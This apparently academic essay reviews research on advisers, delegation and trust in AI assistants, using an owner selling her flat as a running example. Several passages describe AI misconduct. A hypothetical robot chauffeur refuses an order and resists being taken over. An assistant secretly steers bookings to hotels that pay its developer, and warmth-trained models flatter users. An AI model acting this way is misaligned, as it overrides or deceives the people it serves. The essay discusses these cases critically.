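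### Asking the like-minded about shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, gave people a task even further from anyone's values. Americans recruited online had to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", without knowing that the correct answers were random. In between, they answered political questions. They also saw answers from four computer programs, which they believed were other participants. Two of these sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions, and two on only 20%. Within each pair, one source was right on 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, no better than guessing.

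After this learning stage, participants judged 120 new shapes. For each shape, they could choose one of two sources and see its answer before giving their own. They expected a bonus that depended on their performance. The table shows the share of choices that went to each source (25% would mean no preference) and how competent participants rated each source at judging the shapes, on a scale from 0 to 100.

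| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated competence, experiment 1 | Rated competence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded and accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded and guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed and accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed and guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Marks and colleagues conclude that people turn to the politically like-minded even when others are more accurate. Their evidence is a little weaker than this sounds, because the preference for the like-minded guesser over the accurate political opponent was statistically significant in the first experiment (97 participants) but not in the second (101). Participants' ratings were more consistent, since in both experiments they judged the like-minded guesser to be better at the shape task than the opponent who was right four times out of five.

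The design also made politics easier to notice than skill. Each source answered 20 questions of each kind during the learning stage. A like-minded source agreed with the participant on about 16 political questions and an opposed one on about 4, a gap of 12. An accurate source got about 16 shapes right and a guessing one about 10, a gap of 6. To continue to the second stage, participants had to say which sources were more like them, which ruled out more than a third of the first group and nearly half of the second. They didn't have to show that they had noticed which sources were good at shapes. An experiment that made skill as obvious as politics might well have given a different order.

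Still, politics shouldn't have affected the ratings of competence. Marks and colleagues found that these ratings partly explained the choices, meaning that participants turned to like-minded sources partly because they thought those sources were better at the task. These participants would sincerely say that they had chosen on ability.

This could explain some of the disagreement between the two research traditions. In workplace questionnaires, researchers ask people how able a colleague is and how much they trust that colleague, and find that the two go together. If people think a colleague is able partly because they share the colleague's outlook, some of the trust that comes from shared values will appear to come from ability.

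### Dislike or mistaken belief?

A Democrat who ignores a Republican's good advice may think the Republican is bad at the task, or she may know the advice is good and hate to follow it. Showing her the Republican's record should help with the mistaken belief but not with the dislike.

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, tried to separate the two by making wrong answers cost participants more money. They recruited 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans online. Participants rated how likely a non-political news headline was to be true, from 1 to 7. One headline reported a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. Participants then saw a rating from someone who had voted for Biden or for Trump, and rated the headline again. This advice always matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, which also determined the payment, so it was as good as it could be.

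Some participants could earn at most one cent for the second rating, and others could earn up to $10. In the $10 version, participants lost $2 if their rating was one point away from the fact-checkers' and $8 if it was two points away. If Democrats were turning down advice that they believed was good, the larger sum should have persuaded more of them to take it.

Zhang and Rand found that when only a cent was at stake, Democrats moved 68.9% less towards a Republican's rating than towards a fellow Democrat's. A $10 prize didn't reduce the gap. Republicans showed no significant bias with either amount at stake. Democrats also said that Democrats were probably better at the task, and offering them $10 for an accurate answer didn't change what they said. The two parties were in fact almost equally accurate.

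This points to a mistaken belief, but the evidence is weaker because, as Zhang and Rand admit, $10 may not outweigh a dislike of agreeing with a Trump voter. Their participants also came from left-leaning online panels, so the contrast between Democrats and Republicans may not hold nationally.

Participants changed their minds when they were told how accurate each party's members had been. Zhang and Rand told some of them that in 17 out of 20 pairs, each with one Democrat and one Republican, the member of the other party had been more accurate. On average, these participants became about 19 percentage points more favourable to the other party. Those told that their own party's member had been more accurate in 17 of the pairs became about 12 points more favourable to their own party. The experiment did not test whether participants who came to respect the other side's accuracy then took more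 of its advice.

The participants in the shape task also had a record to go on, because they saw after every shape in the learning stage whether the source had been right. But they had to keep count themselves over many trials, with political answers in between, and their counts seem to have become biased in favour of the people they agreed with. A stated score such as "17 out of 20" leaves less room for that bias.

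### Choosing whoever agrees with you

People favour advisers who share their opinions about the question itself, as well as those who share their values. This can be reasonable. If you are right more often than not, and an adviser reaches answers independently, a more accurate adviser will agree with you more often.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments at Oxford, with 360 people in the final analysis, that tested whether people choose advisers this way. In one task, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots and got about 71% right. An adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with them on 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 63%, of the trials, and an adviser who is right 60% of the time would agree on about 54%. Participants never learned the right answers, but they chose the more accurate adviser 57% of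 the time, so they seem to have learned something from the small difference in agreement.

Agreement misleads people when the adviser isn't independent. Jaquiery and Yeung compared an accurate adviser with one who mostly repeated the participant's first answer. In the clearest version, participants gave the dates of historical events. The accurate adviser was off by about 4 years on average, and the agreeing one by about 16. In the practice rounds, the accurate adviser's advice cut people's errors by nearly 10 years, compared with about a year and a half for the agreeing adviser's.

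Participants who saw the right date after each practice question later chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, compared with 49% for those who didn't. Individual choices behind the 49% average varied widely, with some people always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeing one. Jaquiery and Yeung had wrongly expected that most people would prefer agreement without feedback. Only about 30 people took part in each version, but feedback made a large difference.

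Feedback worked much better here than in the shape task. One likely reason is that participants knew nothing about these advisers except their answers, so politics could not affect how they judged the advisers' accuracy. The 12-year gap in accuracy was also hard to miss.

### Picking someone to act for you

In all these experiments the participants kept the final decision. *'Identify the Expert'* (Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, 2023) came closer to delegation, because its participants had to pick an adviser to answer for them. The 600 participants, representative of England and Wales in age and sex, answered ten two-option economics questions and saw the answers of two computerised advisers. The "Expert" always gave the answer that academic economists agree on. The "Populist" gave whichever answer had been most popular in an earlier survey of the public, and was right four times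 out of ten. Participants knew how both advisers worked, but not which was which. They earned £3.15 if they picked the Expert and £1.05 if they picked the Populist.

Only 32.5% of participants picked the Expert, fewer than if they had chosen at random. Leaving out ties, about 85% picked the adviser who had agreed with them more often. Choosing by agreement is a good rule for someone who knows economics, but participants on average got just over five of the ten questions right, about the same as guessing, and they didn't realise how little they knew. On one question, two thirds of them gave the wrong answer and were at least 70% confident in it.

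Their choices weren't illogical given that confidence. Alysandratos and colleagues worked out whom each participant should have picked if the participant's confidence had been justified. Even perfect reasoners with the same beliefs would have picked the Expert only 28.5% of the time.

The second group of 200 also learned how many questions they had got right, which was enough to identify the Expert. Suppose you got four right, and you agreed with one adviser on four questions and with the other on eight. The Expert is always right and so agrees with you on exactly the questions you got right, which means the Expert must be the adviser who agreed with you on four. Yet only 42% of this group picked the Expert. To test whether pride was the reason, a third group saw the same information about a stranger's answers instead of their own. Of these, 34% picked the Expert, so pride doesn't seem to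 be the main reason.

This feedback helped much less than feedback did in the historical dates task, where participants could see which adviser had been right. Here they learned only how well they had done themselves, and had to work out what that implied about the advisers. About 63% of the second group still chose the adviser who agreed with them more, even though they now had enough information to discount that agreement.

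An estate agent who wants a flat owner's business can use the Populist's method. If the owner says she thinks her flat is worth £400,000, an agent who names the same figure will seem to her to know the market. She would learn more by asking for the agent's valuation before giving her own.

### When the delegate could betray you

None of the advisers in these experiments could gain anything by misleading the person who asked them, so the experiments are a clean test of whether people recognise skill. But they leave out the main reason an owner has for caring what her agent wants. If the agent's choice of buyer depends on how much the agent values a tenant's home, the agent's values are direct evidence of what will happen to the tenant, whereas they would be no evidence about coloured shapes.

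People also seem to mind being let down by a person more than they mind bad luck. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser asked people how likely a good outcome would have to be before they gave up a safe payment for a risky one. People demanded a higher probability when another player would decide the outcome than when chance would, although the payoffs were the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion. On this view, a person who loses money because someone took advantage of them suffers from the betrayal as well as the loss.

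The owner who stood to gain £10,000 or lose £30,000 needed an agent with more than a 75% chance of doing well. If she is averse to betrayal, she may accept a 75% chance when the risk is a fall in the market but insist on 85% or 90% when the risk is a dishonest agent.

Betrayal aversion might also lead someone to prefer a forgetful agent to a corrupt one, even if both are equally likely to fail. Bohnet and Zeckhauser did not test this directly, because they compared risks from people with risks from chance, not carelessness with dishonesty. Such a preference would fit the investment games, in which players preferred a generous partner who was bad at puzzles to a greedy one who was good at them.

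A preference like this needn't be a mistake. If being cheated would make the owner miserable for a year, she can reasonably weigh ability against loyalty and choose her sister, even if that means a slightly lower price. But if she feels sure that her sister will also get the best price, she may have made the same mistake as the people who thought their political allies were good at shapes.

Larger stakes are unlikely to correct that mistake by themselves. Zhang and Rand's participants held on to their beliefs when the prize rose a thousandfold, since they already thought they were right. Feedback would help, but a person who sells one flat learns only what it sold for, not what another delegate would have got. She needs evidence from other people's sales, which she could get by asking each candidate for the asking price, sale price and time on the market of the last twenty flats they sold,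 a record her sister won't have.

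## Can an AI assistant be trusted, or only relied on?

The owner could also hand the sale to an AI assistant. It could write the advert, answer buyers, book viewings and, if she gave it the authority, accept an offer. She could ask for its record, as she would with a human candidate. But many philosophers would say that she could only rely on the assistant, however good its record, and that she would be confused if she claimed to trust it.

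### The category-mistake argument

In 2019, a group of experts set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI". One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", because he thinks only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the reasoning behind this kind of objection:

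1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or respects moral obligations, towards whoever trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems can't be trustworthy.

On this view, asking whether an AI system deserves trust is a category mistake. A swindler is untrustworthy because his motives are bad, but an AI system has no motives, so it is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

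*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) examines whether five features of trust apply to AI. A person who trusts someone is confident in them, thinks them competent, is vulnerable to their actions, may feel betrayed if they fail, and expects them to act from a suitable motive. Ryan accepts that the first three can apply to AI. People can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be good at driving, and its passengers are vulnerable to what it does.

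Ryan denies that AI can betray anyone. People are disappointed when a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the couch, but they haven't been betrayed. He borrows a harder case from Herman Tavani, who imagines ordering his robot chauffeur to drive through a red light because he needs to rush his wife to hospital. The robot refuses and resists his attempts to take control of the car. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, since its programming left it no alternative.

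Ryan also denies that AI can have a suitable motive. To act from goodwill, a delegate has to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it, and he argues that a system without feelings can't be moved. To have a moral commitment, a delegate has to be a proper target for blame. If a system has neither goodwill nor commitment, its owner can only predict what it will do, which Ryan calls reliance. He isn't recommending distrust, because people rely on many things that they neither trust nor distrust.

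Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, reach the same conclusion in a slightly different way. They argue that an AI system can't be obliged to act in its user's best interests, and that it is absurd to call a person vulnerable towards an AI. Yet they open with a news report about an American couple who sued Google after Google Maps led their rental car into a dangerous neighbourhood, where attackers robbed and seriously injured them. The couple were plainly vulnerable to a bad route. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis seem to mean that the app couldn't betray the couple, a narrower claim that is much easier to defend.

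### Are the premises true?

The first premise combines theories of trust that disagree with each other. Baier requires goodwill, but Hawley requires only a commitment, so on Hawley's account an AI assistant's lack of warm feelings doesn't rule out trusting it.

The argument is stronger if it rests on commitment. An assistant can produce the sentence "I'll check with you before accepting an offer", and it may check every time. But if it accepts an offer without checking, the owner can't sue it, and it would lose nothing by apologizing. The sentence works as a promise only if some person or company is accountable for it.

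The second premise conflates feelings with goals. Ryan allows that engineers may program an AI system to have motivational states, but denies that it could consciously feel anything. A lack of feeling would be a good reason to say that the system lacks goodwill, but a much weaker reason to say that it has no goals, and its goals will affect which buyer it chooses.

Some philosophers accept that trust requires intentions but lower the standard for having them. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe how Starke and colleagues do this using the "Berlin key", which people can't remove from the lock without locking the door. Because the key helps keep the door locked, Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense, and they count AI systems as agents too. They would have less trust in the "intentions" of a system with discriminatory effects. But nobody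 would hold the key responsible for a burglary, and Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support what people expect of those they trust.

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. An assistant that can write an advert, compare offers and draft a letter to a solicitor doesn't fit that description well. But this doesn't refute him, because the ability to do more tasks doesn't make a system more capable of feeling or a more appropriate target of blame.

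Even if both premises are true, the owner still has to decide whether to use the assistant, and calling this "reliance" can make the decision look simpler than it is. She also relies on her boiler, but the boiler has no discretion. An assistant that picks a buyer may fail because it judges buyers badly, or because it was trained to pursue something she doesn't want, such as closing every sale quickly. She therefore has to ask about its goals as well as its skill.

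### The people behind the system

Ryan has no objection to trusting the people and companies that make AI. At an eBay auction, he says, customers rely on the website and its algorithms, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Margit Sutrop, whose view Durán and Pozzi also discuss, holds that all trust in AI is really trust in the people who design and develop it.

Philip Nickel gives the system a larger role. In one example, a doctor lets an AI application estimate how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery. On Nickel's account, she gives the application some of her discretion and expects it to work as it should. But the designers are morally obligated to make sure that it does, and she trusts them through the application. His account fits the flat sale well, because an assistant that chooses among buyers also has discretion. Durán and Pozzi object that Nickel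 leaves it unclear whom or what the doctor trusts, since the designers are responsible for any harm.

It matters who is responsible, because companies may try to avoid paying. Joanna Bryson warns that they will blame an AI system's autonomy for harm they caused. Andreas Matthias had argued that nobody controls a learning machine enough to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that companies have always had a duty to make sure their products are safe. He thinks it would be absurd for a car maker to deny responsibility for a crash because the car had made its own decision.

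Ryan's reply seems right, and it gives the owner a practical reason to be careful about saying she trusts the assistant. If the assistant sells to a buyer she has ruled out, she gains nothing by thinking that it betrayed her, but she may have a claim against the company.

Trusting the makers isn't enough, however, because a well-meaning company can build a bad assistant. Fei Song therefore argues, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. The philosophers Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion object that a network of people and machines can treat some groups unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine is reliable. So Song's two conditions may not be sufficient, but both could still be necessary.

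### Trust without motives

Another reply to the category-mistake argument is to define trust without reference to motives. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi treat it as relying on something without monitoring it. "Simple trust" means not checking the system, whatever one believes about it. "Reflective trust" means believing the system is trustworthy, even if one still checks it. "Paradigmatic trust" means both believing the system is trustworthy and not checking it.

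Ferrario and Loi illustrate these attitudes with doctors who use a medical AI system. One has used it many times, learned which errors it tends to make and discussed how it works with the engineers, so she no longer checks it. A second believes it works as claimed but still looks for obvious mistakes. A third has stopped checking because his colleagues praise it or it is easy to use. A fourth started the job a few days ago, has no opinion of the system and checks everything.

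The first and third doctors look the same at work because neither checks. But the first doctor's trust is justified because she has good evidence. Ferrario and Loi call it warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness also caused her belief. The third doctor's system may happen to be excellent, but he would probably have trusted a poor one with the same interface.

Ferrario and Loi argue that when an AI system explains its answers, the explanation mainly helps a doctor examine a suspicious result. On this account, that is a form of monitoring and so the opposite of trust, although developers often hope that explanations will increase trust. Explanations may still give patients a reason to trust the doctor and the system as a pair. In that case, patients trust the AI partly because they trust the doctor to check its results.

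Durán and Pozzi ask why someone who merely relies on a thing must keep monitoring it. The question is a good one, since a homeowner can rely on her boiler and hardly ever check it. Ferrario and Loi would have to say that she trusts the boiler. Nguyen, who thinks people can trust a climbing rope, would accept that, but Ryan would say that calling this trust only renames reliance.

Not checking an assistant is also riskier when it acts than when it advises. The doctor sees the system's prediction before she treats the patient, so she can still reject it. If the owner reads the assistant's messages once a week, she may learn about a mistake only after the assistant has accepted an offer.

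People can slip into this kind of trust without deciding to. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis point out that a voice assistant combines many components, such as speech recognition and web search, but its users hear only one voice. Companies design it to seem sociable, and its answers usually don't include how uncertain they are. A user who would question any one of those components may stop questioning the assistant as a whole.

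### What the assistant is for

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, but try to do so without requiring a mind. They argue that an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it should beat, and a heart that beats differently is malfunctioning. Designed objects also have functions, so there are ways they should work. The stronger a system's disposition to work as it should, the more trustworthy it is.

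They think this works better for AI than Hawley's account. Suppose an AI system's commitments come from its design plan, and a careless designer produces a cancer-detection system that can't recognise the most common tumours. The system keeps all its commitments because it does everything in its plan, but nobody would call it as trustworthy as one that finds those tumours. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, but a self-driving car that did this by refusing every destination would not be trustworthy.

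Critics objected that if AI can be trustworthy in this sense, it must also be able to betray people. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that users have a right to expect an AI system to work properly, because norms govern how it should function. The man in Hawley's example, who ate his colleague's leftovers, had no such right to expect them. If betrayal means failing to meet an expectation that someone has a right to hold, then an AI system can betray people. Kelp and Simion add that people already talk of trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old wreck.

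But this right to expect something differs from the right people have against a delegate who breaks a promise. A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts should do, but nobody can demand an explanation from it. Similarly, an AI assistant's function gives its owner a standard for judging it, but if it fails, she has to complain to the company.

A more serious problem is that a system may have a function its users wouldn't like. Critics of Kelp and Simion give the example of YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would still seem to be perfectly trustworthy on Kelp and Simion's account. Kelp and Simion answer that it would be trustworthy only for the task of keeping people watching.

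That answer is consistent, and it fits the view that a person trusts someone to do a particular thing. But it means the owner needs to know what the developer built the assistant to do. If its function is to sell as many insurance policies as possible to people who are moving house, it may be very trustworthy at that and a terrible choice for selling her flat. We could instead judge the assistant by the role it takes on, so that anything acting as an estate agent should do what a good estate agent would do. The owner could then criticise the design itself, because the company would have built something wrong for the job.

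### Two targets of trust

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of when to trust an AI assistant. All of them worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so they were writing about the trustworthiness of companies like their own. They accept that AI systems have no motives or commitments and can't truly betray anyone. But they think people can still speak of trusting these systems, which are complex, opaque and autonomous enough to leave users uncertain about what they will do.

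This last step is hasty, since the owner is also uncertain whether her boiler will survive the winter, but the rest of the account doesn't depend on it. Manzini and colleagues argue that users may trust the assistant, its developer or both, and that they should assess the competence and alignment of each. By alignment they mean fit with the user's values and interests, which includes benevolence and integrity. The table shows what trust in each requires.

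| Target | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
| Developer | It can build an assistant that is able to do the job | It has the skill, motives and commitments needed to build an aligned assistant |

In the table, the motives and commitments that AI systems supposedly lack are requirements for the developer. Someone who accepts Ryan's argument in full can therefore still use most of this account, reading the first row as conditions for reliance and the second as conditions for trust. The developer also needs the technical skill to build an aligned assistant, so good intentions aren't enough.

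Users can be wrong about any of the four conditions. They may overestimate an assistant because of its marketing, or because it writes convincingly even when it is wrong. This is most dangerous when they lack the expertise to challenge it, as many people do in financial matters. They may also underestimate it if they tried an older version, and not realise that the updated one can make payments. And they may assume the developer knows how to ensure the assistant is safe when the developer does not.

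An assistant can also be misaligned without its developer intending it. Manzini and colleagues imagine a company that trains a medical assistant on posts from a Reddit forum where people without medical training discuss their illnesses. Its advice may sound convincing but be unsafe. The company didn't want this, so a user could judge the company's intentions correctly and still be wrong to trust the assistant.

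The reverse happens in their holiday example. A user thinks of her assistant as something like a trusted friend who books trips to suit her tastes, but the developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access to her. The problem is the developer's goals, since the assistant may be very good at booking trips and does exactly what its developer intended.

The user would find this hard to discover from her own experience, because she sees the hotel she stayed in but not the ones the assistant passed over. She might be delighted with every holiday and recommend the assistant to her friends. Suppose the paid hotels cost £15 more per booking than equally good alternatives. Hardly anyone would notice that on a single trip, but over a million bookings users would lose £15 million.

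Manzini and colleagues point out that developers usually try to serve their users because they want people to adopt their products and stay loyal. This is what Hardin calls encapsulated interest. It gives a developer, like an estate agent who hopes for repeat business, little reason to give up payments that users don't know about.

For this reason, Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels. Developers should test how people actually use an assistant, including whether its human-like features lead users to expect too much. They should also make safety and privacy claims precise enough for others to disprove. Finally, regulators, auditors and other outsiders should check those claims, because developers have competing interests and often face few consequences for breaking voluntary commitments. Users need less trust when this evidence is good, though Manzini and colleagues don't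 expect it to remove all uncertainty.

People also lose something when they refuse to use a good assistant. Manzini and colleagues worry that groups that technology has harmed may be more likely to distrust AI assistants, and so miss out on help with education, work or healthcare.

### Where shared context fits

Manzini and colleagues name only competence and alignment as grounds for trust, so shared context has to fit under one of them. They come closest to discussing it when they warn that an assistant may misinterpret its instructions or receive faulty ones. They treat what the assistant then does as a departure from the user's goals, which makes it a failure of alignment.

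The owner's sister sold to the wrong buyer because nobody had told her about the tenant, and a capable assistant from an honest developer could make the same mistake for the same reason. If the owner called this misalignment, the developer might spend months retraining the assistant, when the owner could have solved the problem by telling it about the tenant in one sentence.

A developer can train an assistant to care about users' wishes in general, and even to ask about sitting tenants, without knowing anything about this owner. The assistant has to get the facts about her from her, or from something like her email. Manzini and colleagues could reply that an assistant can't be aligned with someone's values without knowing what they are, which is true if alignment means getting the outcome the user would want.

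Giving the assistant those facts makes the developer's alignment more important. Manzini and colleagues expect assistants to collect a lot of personal information, which would give their developers detailed knowledge of users' lives. An assistant that reads the owner's email may learn how she feels about the tenant, but also that she has to sell by June. If the developer also earns money from buyers, the owner might do better with an assistant that knows less about her.

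She takes a similar risk with her neighbour, but a developer may hold similar information about millions of sellers and use it in the same way against all of them.

### A duty of loyalty

The law already gives human agents who might be tempted in this way a duty of loyalty to the principal. Some scholars have proposed a similar duty for AI assistants or the companies that provide them. If it followed the human version, the developer in the holiday example couldn't secretly take money from hotels to steer a user's booking, and the owner's developer couldn't use her June deadline for a buyer's benefit. The company would be legally obliged to treat the owner well, so she would no longer have to work out whether it had a commercial reason to do so.

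Such a duty would have to bind a company, since an assistant has no money to pay damages. But it may be hard to say which company, because one firm may make the underlying model, a second may turn it into an assistant, and a third may supply the tool that makes the bookings. Manzini and colleagues call this a problem of "many hands". The firm that made the model may not foresee every use of it, and the firm that sells the assistant may have no access to the model's workings. A law could make the firm that deals with the user responsible for the whole service and leave it to recover its losses from the others. That would be simple for the user, though it might discourage small firms from offering assistants.

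Loyalty to one user can also harm someone else. If the owner wanted her tenant out, a perfectly loyal assistant might help her pressure him into leaving. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose values an assistant should follow when the user's would harm others. Human agents face limits on what they may do for a client, and a duty of loyalty for AI would need similar limits.

A conflict may also arise if the buyer negotiates through an assistant from the same developer, because the developer would then owe loyalty to both sides of the sale. It could keep each side's information separate and let each assistant argue for its own user. But if it trained both assistants to close sales quickly, each might concede too easily, and neither user would know.

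Consent could also weaken the duty. If the law lets a company take payments from hotels once the user has agreed, the company can put that agreement in the terms that people accept without reading. A stricter rule could require the assistant to mention the payment when it recommends the hotel, and to show the best alternative that hasn't paid. The user could then decide whether the recommended hotel was worth another £15.

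## What do people look at when they hand a task to an AI?

People readily tell researchers how much they trust an AI system, whether or not philosophers are right that nobody can trust one. A person who rates her trust in a chatbot at six out of seven may mean only that she expects it to work. Her rating can still help explain why she would let it book a flight but wouldn't let it accept an offer for her flat.

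### From advice to action

In 2004, long before AI assistants existed, John Lee and Katrina See proposed that trust in automation depends on how people see its performance (how well it works), process (how it goes about the job) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). Performance corresponds to competence, and purpose roughly to shared goals. Shared context has no clear place in the list, perhaps because an autopilot can work with little information about the particular pilot.

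Later research pointed mainly to performance. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues pooled earlier studies of trust in robots and found that features of the system, such as its reliability, predicted trust better than features of the user or the surroundings, according to *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026). The review *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) likewise reports that changing the agent affects trust more than changing anything else. But it counts personality and human-like appearance among the agent's features, along with reliability, so the agent's features could matter most even if its competence does not.

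*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when people turn down a machine's help. People become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans. They rely on algorithms less for tasks they consider subjective. They also resist medical AI, partly because they fear it will neglect their unique circumstances. That fear is about context, since a patient may accept that a system is right more often than her doctor and still doubt that it knows what is unusual about her.

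Most of the older research concerned machines that gave advice and left the decision to a person. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes consulting an AI from delegating to it, which means transferring the authority to decide. It describes a classic view that people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. On this view, an owner could trust an AI's valuation and still set the price herself because she trusts her own valuation more.

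*Belief Updating and Delegation* treats accepting an AI's suggested line of code as delegation. But a programmer can read the line before accepting it, while an AI assistant selling a flat may accept an offer before the owner has seen it. The owner therefore has to ask whether the assistant has permission to accept offers and knows enough about her to choose a buyer. Neither question arises when the assistant only tells her what the flat is worth.

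### Ability and a friendly manner

Competence still has a large effect on trust in AI chatbots. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of competence and warmth, varying the two separately. In this part of the study, 58 people chatted with all nine combinations, each discussing one topic (biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships), and rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

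The table shows how much the average rating rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality.

| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 2.31 | 0.60 |
| Usefulness | 3.02 | 0.53 |
| Closeness to the chatbot | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Human-likeness | No significant effect | 1.31 |

The competence instructions raised participants' ratings of competence by 2.97 points, and the warmth instructions raised ratings of warmth by 2.83. These changes were about equal, so their size doesn't explain why competence affected trust more. Competence therefore seems to matter much more for trust than warmth does, at least in conversations like these.

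Most of the effect of competence on trust came from avoiding incompetence. Trust rose by 1.97 points from minimal to medium competence, but by only 0.34 from medium to maximal.

Warmth increased closeness more than competence did, but it also had some effect on trust. Part of that effect may come from participants misjudging ability, because they rated the warmest version 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. In the experiment on coloured shapes, participants similarly overrated the skill of people who shared their politics. Kadambi and colleagues didn't test whether perceived competence explained warmth's effect on trust.

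People felt closer to the chatbot and found it more human when they discussed personal topics such as relationships with it, rather than biology or history, but their trust in it did not differ significantly.

A friendly manner is also poor evidence of shared goals, since con artists are often friendly. Kadambi and colleagues changed how the chatbot spoke but gave it nothing to gain from misleading anyone, so their experiment shows that tone matters less than ability, but not how much people care about an AI's goals. Users may even have a reason to be wary of warmth. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which training language models to be warmer made them less reliable and more likely to flatter, particularly with vulnerable users.

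### A machine with goals of its own

People care more about an AI's goals when those goals could lose them money. For *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained AI agents to play Coins, a game in which two players, each with their own colour, move around a small room collecting coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses two points.

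McKee and colleagues trained some agents to value only their own score and others to value their partner's score as well. The selfish agents took every coin they could reach, while the prosocial ones learned to leave their partner's coins alone. To vary competence, McKee and colleagues made one agent of each kind clumsy by giving each of its moves a 50% chance of being replaced with a random one.

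In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with these agents for ten cents a point. They preferred either prosocial agent to either selfish one. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one. The earlier calculation about the owner's ex-husband would predict this, since a clumsy selfish agent takes fewer of its partner's coins.

The players' scores, which affected how much money they earned, were a good predictor of which agents they preferred. But their impressions of how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent was also helped predict their preferences, even after accounting for scores. In a later study, 301 people played one round with an agent, then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions predicted this choice better than their scores did.

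These results are compatible with those of Kadambi and colleagues, because warmth meant different things in the two experiments. The chatbot seemed warm because of how it spoke. The agents in Coins didn't speak, so players judged their intentions from what they did with the coins. People may reasonably give much more weight to how an agent treats their money than to a chatbot's tone.

But the agents in this game were partners rather than delegates, since nobody had asked them to collect coins on their behalf. Players could also see every coin the agents took, whereas the traveller whose assistant favours hotels that pay its developer sees only the hotel she stayed in. McKee and colleagues show that people respond to an AI's selfishness when they can see it, but not whether people would suspect selfishness they can't see.

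### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler and colleagues directly asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about such hidden goals. Each person considered nine everyday tasks from a list of 45, one from each of nine areas such as travel, health and personal finance. For every task, they rated how far the AI agent would serve "the platform provider's business goals rather than your personal needs". Wheeler and colleagues don't report the answers, or whether people who suspected the provider were less willing to delegate.

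On a scale from 1 to 5, the 2,601 trust ratings averaged 3.02 for an AI agent, 3.41 for a human worker and 3.43 for a human and an AI working together. People therefore trusted the human-AI team about 0.4 points more than the AI alone, but about as much as the human alone.

These figures don't show what purpose the human served. Respondents rated how much they trusted each delegate to complete the task for them, which could refer to the delegate's skill, its motives or both. Someone who gave an AI financial assistant 2 out of 5 might have expected it to make arithmetic mistakes, or to favor whichever bank paid the most for a recommendation.

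Respondents who trusted the AI more, whatever they meant by trust, wanted to delegate more to it. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much of each task respondents would want an AI to do, and scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (all). After adjusting for respondents' other answers, each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more delegation. Someone who trusted the AI completely would therefore want about 1.9 points more delegation than someone who didn't trust it at all, which is almost half the scale.

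Previous use of AI for the same task was associated with 0.16 more delegation, and worry about privacy made no measurable difference. But these are correlations between answers to one survey, and a respondent who likes the idea of an AI booking her holiday may rate both trust and delegation highly. Previous use is just as hard to interpret, because experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to try it.

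People can also keep a task for reasons unrelated to the delegate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives the example of a worker who believes an agent is highly accurate but won't delegate because the task is personally meaningful. Respondents wanted somewhat less automation if they worried that it would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling. An owner who has lived in her flat for twenty years might write the advert herself for the same reason, even if she knew the assistant would write a better one.

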